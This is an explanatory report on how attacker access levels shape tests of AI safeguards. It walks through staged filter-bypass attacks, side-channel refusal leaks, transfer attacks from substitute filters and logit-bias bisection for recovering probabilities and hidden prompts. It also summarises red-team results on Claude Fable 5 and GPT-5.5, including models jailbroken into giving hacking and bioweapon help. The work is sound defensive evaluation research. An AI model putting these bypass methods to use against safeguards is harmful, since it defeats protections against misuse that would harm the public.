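# Choosing attacker access levels when testing AI safeguards

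## What an attacker can see and change, and why the tester has to choose

Companies that build large language models use safeguards, which are technical measures to stop the models from giving harmful help. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, or filter its inputs and outputs. Testers usually check whether a safeguard works by having somebody attack it. They first need a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. What the attacker can see and change is called the access level. It ranges from a chat window to a full copy of the model on the attacker's own computers, and a safeguard that stops an attacker who has only the chat window may be useless against one who has the copy.

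What an attacker can see and change depends largely on how the developer releases the model. People can use a closed model only through its provider's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the input, the model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. It adds a second vector for the token's position because the meaning of a word typically depends on where it stands in the sentence, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Many layers of arithmetic then transform these vectors, producing intermediate results called activations. The model uses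 the last activations to calculate a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through the next step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

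Here z stands for the logits and T is a setting called the temperature. With T at 1, "cat" gets 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. The log-probability of "cat" is the natural logarithm of 0.659, or about −0.42. The program then draws one token at random in these proportions, which is called sampling. A low temperature favours the leader and a high one flattens the field: at 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to 0.86, and at 2 it falls to 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from its own formula.)

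*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes text generation as a loop that runs one token at a time. The model calculates the next token from a single sequence containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and the answer so far. The sampled token joins the sequence and the calculation starts again. Refusal training acts inside this loop by changing the model's weights so that the opening words of a refusal become very probable after a harmful request. A filter is a separate program outside the loop, often a second model, that reads the text and blocks it or lets it through.

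### Seven kinds of access

An attacker with the least access can only send text to a service and read the text it returns. If the service refuses a request, the attacker can change the wording and try again. Most published attacks need nothing more. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to break its safety rules through the prompt, and classifies 28 of them as needing only queries to the target. Three of those 28 also use a second model that the attacker controls.

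An attacker gains a little more by learning which component refused a request. A deployed system may have an input filter, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and an output filter, and a refusal with no explanation could come from any of them. An attacker who knows which one refused can concentrate on getting past it.

Log-probabilities show how close an attempt came to making the model comply. Two refusals can read the same even though the model was almost certain to refuse in one case and nearly complied in the other. An attacker who can see log-probabilities can keep each small change that helps, long before any visible answer improves.

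Prefilling lets the attacker write the first words of the model's answer. The model continues from there, skipping the opening where it would probably have refused.

With fine-tuning through a service, the attacker supplies example conversations and the provider trains a copy of the model on them. The attacker changes the copy's weights without seeing them. The effect lasts across conversations, whereas a prompt or a prefilled opening affects only the conversation it is used in.

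A prompt can contain only tokens from the vocabulary, but an attacker with access to embeddings can set the vectors directly, including to values that correspond to no token. This is called an embedding-space attack. An attacker with access to activations can interfere in the same way between the model's layers. Changing activations or weights, rather than the input, is called model tampering.

An attacker with the full weights can do everything above. They can also compute gradients, which measure how small changes to the input or the weights affect the output, and use them to choose which changes to try. They can train the model for as long as they like and run it without any filters, and no provider can monitor them or close their account.

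| What the attacker has | Usual label | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text output | Black-box | Yes | Yes |
| Which component refused | Grey-box | Not as a rule, though the form of a refusal may give it away | Yes, the attacker runs every component |
| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | Some services have offered them | Yes |
| Prefilling | Grey-box | Some services have offered it | Yes |
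| Fine-tuning through a service | Grey-box | Some services, for some models | Yes, and with no need for a service |
| Embeddings and activations | Grey-box to read, white-box to change | No | Yes |
| Full weights | White-box | No, short of theft or a leak | Yes |

The labels in the table mostly follow Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call access to token scores "blackbox (with logits)" and assume that the attacker sees the score of every possible token. Xu and colleagues consider only black-box and white-box attackers, and exclude fine-tuning and prefilling by assumption because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour. A report that a safeguard resists black-box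 attacks may therefore leave unclear how it fares against someone who can read probabilities or write the start of the answer, so it is safer to list the access the attacker had.

### Knowledge of the design, and budget

Access is often confused with two other parts of a threat model. One is what the attacker knows about the design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should keep messages safe even if the enemy captures everything but the key. By the same principle, someone testing safeguards should assume the attacker knows which filters exist and how the developer trained them. An attacker with that knowledge may still have only a chat window, while someone who downloads a model's weights can know nothing about its safety training.

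The comparison with ciphers is imperfect. A cipher's key is small and easy to replace. The nearest equivalent in a closed model is probably its weights, which are enormous and which the developer cannot replace quickly. An open-weight model has no equivalent secret because its weights are public.

The other part is the attacker's budget of queries, computing and time. GCG, a well-known attack that uses gradients to search for a string to add to a request, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, according to Nasr and colleagues. That makes 256,000 queries to find a string of 20 tokens. An attacker with the weights can run them in private, but a customer who sent close to that many harmful requests through a closed service would give the provider many chances to notice.

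Testers treat the attacker's budget differently. Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a large amount of computing power at every access level because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how many resources it takes to break. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, instead measure the effort required. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. A red team, a group the developer pays to attack the system, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, which produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. If a member does something that would have led to a ban, the developer leaves the account open and adds the time the member would have lost to the ban. Both designs are reasonable, but a developer cannot tell from a high success rate in the first kind of test whether a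 novice would have given up.

### The tester's own access

Testers have an access level too, and it need not match the attacker's. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for outside organisations that check models for dangerous capabilities. Each combines access to the model with information about it and time to work:

- Access Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information.
- Access Level 2 adds log-probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data without the provider's checks.
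- Access Level 3 adds activations, gradients and the filters themselves, along with comprehensive information about the system.

They match these to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from best practice through the state of the art to more innovative methods.

Even the lowest of these levels goes beyond what a customer has. It includes versions of the model without refusal training, its raw reasoning, and the option of switching the filters off. Charnock and colleagues still call this black-box access because the evaluator sees only outputs, but no ordinary attacker on a closed model has this much access. The evaluators get it because they mostly want to know what a model can do, and safeguards can hide that. In a test of the safeguards themselves, a version without them serves mainly as a baseline.

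In practice, evaluators have often had less access than the scheme calls for. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Government institutes have had better access to filters. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with the scores those filters produced.

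A tester can therefore have more access than an attacker, or less. A government tester who reads a filter's scores has more access than a customer. A tester who may only send prompts to a model that customers can fine-tune has less access than the attacker, so a low success rate in that test is weak evidence of safety. For this situation, Charnock and colleagues cite a recommendation from the AI Evaluator Forum that evaluators should get fine-tuning access wherever users have it.

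### What a success rate counts

Most tests report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets the harmful output. The figure means little unless readers also know who or what judged the output and how many times the attack was tried on each request.

In an invented set of ten harmful requests, the model complies with one request on 50% of tries, with each of four others on 5% of tries, and never with the remaining five. If p is the chance of compliance on one try, the chance of at least one compliance in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

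| Tries per request | The request at 50% | Each of the four at 5% | The five at 0% | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0% | 7% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99% | 0% | 50% |

The model, the safeguard and the wording of the requests are the same in every row, and only the number of tries changes. More tries can't raise the success rate above 50% here, because the last five requests have no chance of succeeding. An attacker with more access, such as the ability to prefill the opening of the response or do some fine-tuning, may have a chance above zero on those five.

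Published comparisons have given competing attacks different numbers of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG on the same model. The study generated 392 responses to each request for the new attack and judged the most promising one, but generated only one response for GCG. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, without any attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat at high temperature. With 50 tries each, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% on that model, though under a different judge.

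The judge matters about as much. In one of their calculations, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the judge undercounts successes on one system and overcounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. An observer would wrongly conclude that one system is clearly safer.

### Stating the attacker, and choosing the access

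*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers write down some of these choices before testing. It describes five steps: state the requirements that the safeguards must meet, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is sufficient. The statement of requirements should ideally name the threat actors that the developer has in mind and any assumptions made. A requirement such as "Safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model" becomes testable only once the developer specifies which users it covers and what access they have.

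The institute's list covers measures that keep bad actors off the system, measures that block harmful use by people who are on it, and measures that keep both working over time. It leaves out security against theft of the model, which is sensible because guarding a data centre takes different skills from training a model to refuse. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards institute NIST, similarly separates unauthorised access, such as a break-in, from unauthorised use of legitimate access. A closed model can therefore pass a safeguard evaluation on the assumption that its weights stay secret, and somebody other than the tester has to show that they will.

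There are two defensible ways to choose the tester's access level. One is to give the tester the access the expected attacker will have, with the filters set as they will be in service. The test then measures what the developer wants to know, which is how well the safeguards will work against that attacker. The other is to give the tester more access, in the hope of measuring a success rate at least as high as a realistic attacker could reach. Google DeepMind takes this second approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Because a real attacker may put in far more effort than a red team, the red team could be given full knowledge of the safeguards or looser safeguards to attack. NIST tells testers to consider every level of access a threat actor might have, from a limited service to the model's parameters, and to find the lowest level that suffices for the attack.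 It also suggests giving the red team extra access to compensate for having less time or expertise than the attacker.

Clymer and colleagues give the red team means equal to or greater than the novice's, but they warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies without improving safety. A developer learns little about customers who will never have the weights by finding that someone who does have them can remove refusal training.

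Extra access raises the measured attack success rate only if the tester has an attack that uses it well. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks on language models are still unreliable, and they generally recommend methods that work on the text itself. A tester who has the weights but relies on a poor gradient attack can therefore report a lower success rate than a patient customer would reach by rewording the request. That result would not be an upper limit on what weaker attackers can do, although some researchers argue that attacks through the weights provide one.

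## Closed models behind filters, where the attacker sees only text and refusals

Some providers of closed models back up refusal training with input and output filters for the most dangerous subjects. Detailed attack results exist for two such systems. One is a research pipeline that its makers built from open-weight models so they could attack it and publish the details. The other is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly in June 2026.

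### A filter pipeline and a staged attack

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) puts filters on both sides of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. An input filter scores each request from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the user gets an empty reply and the request isn't passed to the model. Otherwise the model answers, and an output filter scores the answer in the same way. The output filter doesn't receive the request, so wording that gets past the input filter has no direct effect on it. To get a harmful answer, the attacker has to get past both filters and the model's refusal training with a single request.

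A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of a set of harmless queries, which favours the defence because most services could tolerate only a far lower rate. The best filters used Gemma 2, a general-purpose model that the researchers had only prompted with instructions and a few examples. They outperformed ShieldGemma, a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned for filtering.

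The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a dataset of requests with no plausible innocent purpose. An automated judge rated the answers, and only those with the highest harmfulness rating counted as successes. PAP, an existing attack that rewords requests using persuasion techniques, was allowed 40 tries at each request. Its success rate against the Gemma 2 pipeline was 0%.

PAP isn't designed to get past filters, so McKenzie and colleagues designed STACK, an adaptive attack, meaning one tuned to the safeguard under test. STACK develops a way past each component separately, then combines them in one request. It uses PAP on the model and adds text, found by automated search, to get past the filters. The attacker had no access to weights or scores, and could see only whether a request got through and, if it didn't, which component had stopped it. The researchers also ruled out prefilling,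 which a provider can easily switch off. The best version of the attack succeeded on 71% of the requests.

Three other finished versions did less well, though their parts had worked individually. The added text also interfered with the model's answers, so with the filters off, plain PAP got more harmful answers than STACK. The filters therefore still made the attacker's results worse, but a developer who tested only with PAP would have reported a perfect score for a pipeline that fails most of the time against a better attack.

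### What a refusal gives away

An attacker who can tell which filter refused can need far fewer tries. Suppose one string in 1,000 gets past the input filter and, independently, one in 1,000 gets past the output filter, and the attacker tries pairs of strings at random. If all refusals look the same, the attacker has to find both strings at once, which takes a million tries on average. If each refusal shows which filter was responsible, the attacker can find the first string in about 1,000 tries, keep it, and find the second in about 1,000 more.

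Real searches are more efficient than random guessing. STACK tests each string on 16 requests and favours strings that get more requests through, so it can build on partial success. But the number that get through helps only if the attacker knows which filter blocked the rest. The attacker also has to work through the components in order, because a refusal by the input filter hides what the later ones would have done.

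According to McKenzie and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's API (the interface through which programs use the model) disclosed which component had blocked a request. For OpenAI's GPT-5, an attacker could work out which component was responsible from side channels, which are indirect signals such as response time. If the input filter blocks a request, the refusal can arrive sooner because the model doesn't have to write anything.

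They suggest that providers make all refusals look alike, for instance by having the model itself write the refusal when a filter blocks a request. To keep response times from revealing which stage blocked a request, a provider can run every request through all the stages, though this wastes some computing. They also advise against releasing the filters, or closely related models, as open weights or through a separate moderation service. A filter trained on private data, or built on an unpublished model, is harder to imitate.

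### Practising on a substitute

Hiding the source of a refusal doesn't stop an attacker who can practise on an imitation of the system. In another test, McKenzie and colleagues built a substitute pipeline with filters based on Qwen3 and much simpler instructions. With full access to the substitute, including its scores, they searched for text that got past its filters, then used that text against the Gemma 2 pipeline. This transfer attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests.

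The paper slightly overstates the result by presenting this as an attack with no access to the target. To save time, the researchers picked the best strings by checking them against the target's individual filters. Without that access, an attacker would have to test combinations on the whole pipeline, which the researchers think is feasible but did not do. The attack would fail against an output filter that checks the answer while the model is still writing it, and some providers may prefer such filters because users wait less.

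The two attacks differed in more than whether the attacker knew which component refused. They were also tuned on different filters, and the staged search took 507 hours of computing on H100 graphics chips while the transfer search took 15. The gap between 71% and 33% therefore doesn't measure the value of knowing which component refused. The 33% does show that a search using little compute on somebody else's filters can be quite effective.

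### Claude Fable 5 and its testers

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, but it has more safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable's new filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. In the apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category.

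That is close to the feedback McKenzie and colleagues want providers to hide, since it shows that a filter intervened and on what subject. It is also useful to honest developers, who need to know when to send a request to another model. This may happen fairly often, because Anthropic tuned the filters to err on the side of blocking, and at launch they triggered in a little under 5% of sessions.

The published tests mostly cover the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or creating ransomware, that its earlier models could usually complete, so a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. It distinguished jailbreaks that unlock one task from universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all of the tasks.

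| Tester | System attacked | Access and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its launch filters | Open-ended testing by hand and by program; a few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions within hours; later some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete long ones |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours; no API and no rewinding after a block | No universal jailbreak; two that each unlocked one task |
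| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions under the same limits | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run, with rewinding | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual filters |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable's filters | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five more looking for a universal one | One exploit of the Firefox browser and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |

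Two more companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of the tasks they tried, including ransomware, on which 10a Labs spent about 20 hours. Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent harmful single questions with and without 30 published jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Yet the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single questions in only a few hours. As with PAP and STACK, a zero success rate for existing attacks did not predict whether a new one would work.

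The bounty figures are weaker evidence than they look because participants had less access than a paying customer. About 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours is 100 an hour, which people can manage by hand. A customer with the API can write a program that sends far more, and Anthropic acknowledges that the lack of API access ruled out highly automated attacks. The private bounty's 2,000 failures also don't rule out a low success rate. If the tries were independent, a success rate as high as 0.15% per try would still produce 2,000 straight failures about one time in 20, and an attacker who could send 100,000 such tries would expect about 150 successes.

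Anthropic expected the filters to hold for several days against top experts. The UK institute's results roughly fit that expectation, though the institute called them interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models based on the time taken. The institute had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model uses tools, so some of that time went into building the test.

### The withdrawal on 12 June

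Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

A safeguard failure did play a part. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic has an interest in calling the bypass minor, but it supports the claim by reporting that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave the attacker no ability that other models lacked.

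By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

### Six hours with ChatGPT

The UK institute has also tested OpenAI's safeguards. Its red team got hacking advice out of the newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to the Indian Express. This is almost certainly the test of GPT-5.5 that CNAS (2026), a US think tank, dates to April 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the red team found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including requests that have the model carry out several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

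The six-hour figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the team could see. If the team could read the filters' scores, which OpenAI has shared with the institute before, a customer without them would probably have needed longer. The figure also excludes the years the team's members have spent learning to do this, and most criminals would have to make up for that missing experience somehow.

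### What an attacker can do with text alone

The simplest thing an attacker can do with this access is keep trying. In a session described by The Indian Express, an unnamed chatbot refused the institute's questions about a biological weapon, but eventually answered after the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind STACK, estimates the cost of this sort of persistence. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would need to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all domains and $24 for cybersecurity alone.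 FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated the cost at more than $14,000.

A price is more useful than a success rate alone because a developer can compare it with an attacker's budget. A safeguard that costs $14,000 to break might not stop the novice in Clymer and colleagues' work, who can spend up to $30,000, although the true price for the two stronger models could be far higher. The price could also be lower for a skilled attacker. FAR.AI's figures assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

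An attacker can also practise on a model that nobody else can monitor. GCG needs gradients, so its developers had to use open models, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* reported that the strings it found also worked on closed ones. Matt Fredrikson, one of those researchers, now runs Gray Swan, which hosted the Fable 5 bounty. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026), he discussed jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to frontier systems. These examples show that jailbreaks can transfer, but not how often they do.

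Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer from one model to another if it works strongly on the first model and if the two models represent text internally in similar ways. An attacker can increase the similarity by training the first model on the target's answers, even if those answers are only to harmless questions. Anthropic introduced its distillation filter to stop competitors from copying Fable 5, but the filter may also make this training harder.

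### Limits, bans and repairs

A provider can respond to an attacker in ways that no filter test measures. Hadley (2026), the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, points out that the developer of a hosted model can change it, limit its use, take it offline and monitor what each customer does with it. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

The number of queries an attack needs therefore matters a lot. STACK's search for a way past the input filter ran 20 times with 1,024 rounds each, and its search for a way past the output filter ran 60 times with 512 rounds each. If every round tests just one string on 16 requests, that is about 819,000 queries, nearly all of them about weapons or similar subjects. The researchers ran them on their own machines. On a live service, a limit on queries per account would slow the search, and the volume could reveal the attack,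 as with GCG. The transfer attack is much harder to detect because, once the strings are ready, it sends the target only 40 rewordings of each request.

Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It can close the accounts involved, but a ban hurts an attacker only if a new account is hard to get. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a criminal who said he had bought a grey-market key to Claude's API for $4. At that price, a ban probably hurts mainly by interrupting the attacker's work.

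Repairs to safeguards may also slow attackers. Trajectory Labs had an attack that worked on an earlier version of Fable's safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to continue during deployment. It also reproduces and repairs jailbreaks that people report. An attacker therefore can't count on a jailbreak continuing to work, particularly if using it reveals it to the provider. Repairs also make earlier test results out of date and can introduce new weaknesses, so testers have to attack the repaired version too.

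### When extra information makes up for time

Real attackers usually have more time than testers. The public bounty's 1,000 hours would take one person about six months of full-time work, but ten people could do it in two and a half weeks. Giving testers extra information is a fair substitute for that time if a patient attacker could have obtained it. For example, testers could be told which component refused, because attackers can often work that out from the form or timing of refusals.

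An attacker who sees only whether each request is blocked can estimate how well a string works by trying it on many requests and counting the successes. If the true success rate is near 50%, it takes about 400 requests to estimate it to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. A tester who can read the filter's scores can tell from far fewer requests whether a change to the string helped. This saves the tester time, but it also avoids hundreds of suspicious requests that a provider might have noticed, so the developer should include the risk of detection when estimating the attacker's effort.

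An attacker with only a chat window can't get the filters' weights, however long they try. At best they can use a substitute, and McKenzie and colleagues' 33% success rate gives some idea of how well a crude one can work. A tester who attacks the filters through their weights may find real flaws, but the resulting success rate doesn't measure what a customer could achieve with a few more months.

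Extra information also can't make up for freedoms that customers have and testers lack. Telling the bounty participants exactly how Fable's filters worked would not have let them automate their attempts or rewind a conversation. For a model sold through an API, testers need API access first. The developer can then show them the filters' verdicts to save time, and let them keep their accounts after a violation if it accounts for how bans would hinder real attackers, as Clymer and colleagues do.

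## OpenAI's API, which exposed probabilities and fine-tuning and then narrowed both

The access level of a closed model is a product decision that the provider can change with any release. OpenAI's API has at various times let customers read log-probabilities, raise or lower the scores of individual tokens, and train a copy of a model on their own data. As of early December 2026, its newest models return no log-probabilities, and its fine-tuning platform is due to stop accepting all new training jobs in a month. Google has also withdrawn log-probabilities from some of its models.

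Customers had ordinary uses for these features. A program that sorts emails can use the probability of its answer as a measure of confidence, and a company can fine-tune a model to use its own terminology. But the features also helped people attack the models.

### Why a probability tells an attacker more than a refusal

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting to comply with a harmful request, and a small change in wording raises the chance to 0.2%. An attacker who sees only text gets a refusal almost every time with either wording, and would need about 23,000 tries of each to tell which works better, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An attacker who can read the log-probability of a token that would open a compliant answer needs only one query for each wording, since the first gives −6.9 and the second −6.2.

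Nine such doublings would take the chance from 0.1% to just over 50%, and with text alone the first few are practically invisible.

The score is still an imperfect guide, because a model can begin agreeably and then refuse, or comply with a useless answer. Log-probabilities also come from the model, not the separate filters around it, so they help an attacker get past refusal training but don't show whether an output filter would block the finished answer.

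### How two harmless features combine

Services that offer log-probabilities normally return them only for the few most likely tokens. After a harmful request, those are probably the first tokens of refusals, and the token the attacker cares about ranks too low to appear. An attacker can get around this with logit bias, a feature that lets customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax, for instance to stop a model from using a certain word. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), OpenAI allowed a bias between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens.

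With the temperature at 1, the log-probability of token i is

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. If a token needs an added bias b to draw level with the top token, its logit was b lower to begin with. Therefore

log p(target) = log p(top) − b

If the top token has a log-probability of −0.5, its probability is about 61%. If the target token needs a bias of 6.2 to overtake it, the target's log-probability is −0.5 − 6.2 = −6.7, which is a probability of about 0.12%. The −0.5 has to come from a query without bias, because a bias changes the sum in the formula.

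To find b, the attacker can use a bisection search, which halves the range of possible values with every query. They set the temperature to zero, so that the service always picks the top token, and try a bias of 50. If the target token appears, b is below 50, and they try 25 next. If the token still appears at 6.25 but not at 3.125, b lies between those two values. With a starting range of 0 to 100, the attacker needs 14 queries to find b to within 0.01. One more query gives the top token's log-probability, for a total of 15. Finding b to within 0.001 would take three more queries.

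Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, describe the same search. (They print the last step as adding the bias, which is wrong if the bias is a positive number.)

The search works even if the service returns no log-probabilities. The attacker can't calculate the target's exact probability, but can still learn how far the target is behind the top token, which is usually enough to tell which of two wordings is closer to working. Hiding log-probabilities therefore conceals little if the provider still allows logit bias and a temperature of zero.

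*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes an API that was even more convenient for attackers because it applied the bias before returning the log-probabilities of the top few tokens. In the example above, an attacker could add a bias of 10 to the target and read both tokens' new log-probabilities in a single reply, about −0.04 for the target and −3.84 for the former top token. The target is now 3.8 ahead, so it was 6.2 behind without the bias.

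### What researchers extracted

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* used these features to copy part of a model's weights. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its last vector of activations by a large matrix. The vector is much shorter than the list of logits, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues give a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and an estimated vector length of about 4,600, so the logits can vary in only about 4,600 independent ways, however many prompts the attacker sends. An attacker who collects enough complete sets of logits can count those ways to find the vector's length, and can then work out the matrix up to an unknown linear transformation.

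No commercial service returned complete sets of logits, so the attack had to rebuild them through logit bias. For under $20 it recovered the final matrix of Ada and Babbage, two small OpenAI models. It also found the vector length of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and recovering that model's whole matrix was estimated to cost under $2,000.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder, but left some of the features it relied on. In 2025 Nazir and colleagues still described OpenAI's API as offering logit bias, a way of always picking the top token, and that token's log-probability. Those features are enough for the slower search by bisection. Finding the log-probability of every token in GPT-3.5 Turbo's vocabulary this way would take about 1.4 million queries, which is a serious obstacle to stealing a weight matrix. But an attacker needs only 15 queries to find the log-probability of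 one token after one harmful request, so a change that protects the weights quite well may do little to protect the model's refusals.

The stolen matrix is also of limited use for breaking safeguards because it is only one layer. An attacker needs the rest of the model to compute gradients back to the input or to train away its refusals. Log-probabilities pose a more relevant danger because they can reveal a hidden prompt, such as the developer's instructions that precede the user's message. Those instructions may include rules about what to refuse.

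Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from log-probabilities over many steps of text generation. It recovered exactly 60% of the coding prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, word for word, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. With fewer steps in training, the method recovered 57% of these prompts from Llama 2 Chat but only 22% from the newer Llama 3 Instruct. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's more thorough training in safety and following instructions makes its prompts harder to recover.

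### Which models still return log-probabilities

OpenAI has removed and restored log-probabilities more than once. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says they first disappeared with o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The original GPT-5 didn't return them either. They came back for GPT-5.1, and customers running tests in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found them in several later models up to GPT-5.4.

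OpenAI has since narrowed the feature again. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability settings unless they have switched reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow reasoning to be switched off. For the newest models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists both log-probabilities and temperature as unsupported. The loss of temperature control should make a bisection search less reliable because the attacker can no longer force the model to pick the top token.

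Google's change was quicker. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, as a way to see why Gemini chose one word over another. Less than a year and a half later, the feature is gone from the Gemini 3 models. Customers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that it stopped working from one day to the next. Another customer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and the reply on Google's forum said it was intended.

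Anthropic offers an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's API use Claude instead. The Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

| Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently yes, with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 | Yes in customers' tests, with some errors |
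| Gemini 3 models, including 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes according to J_Kvt, though another customer had reported losing them on 2.5 |
| Claude through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |

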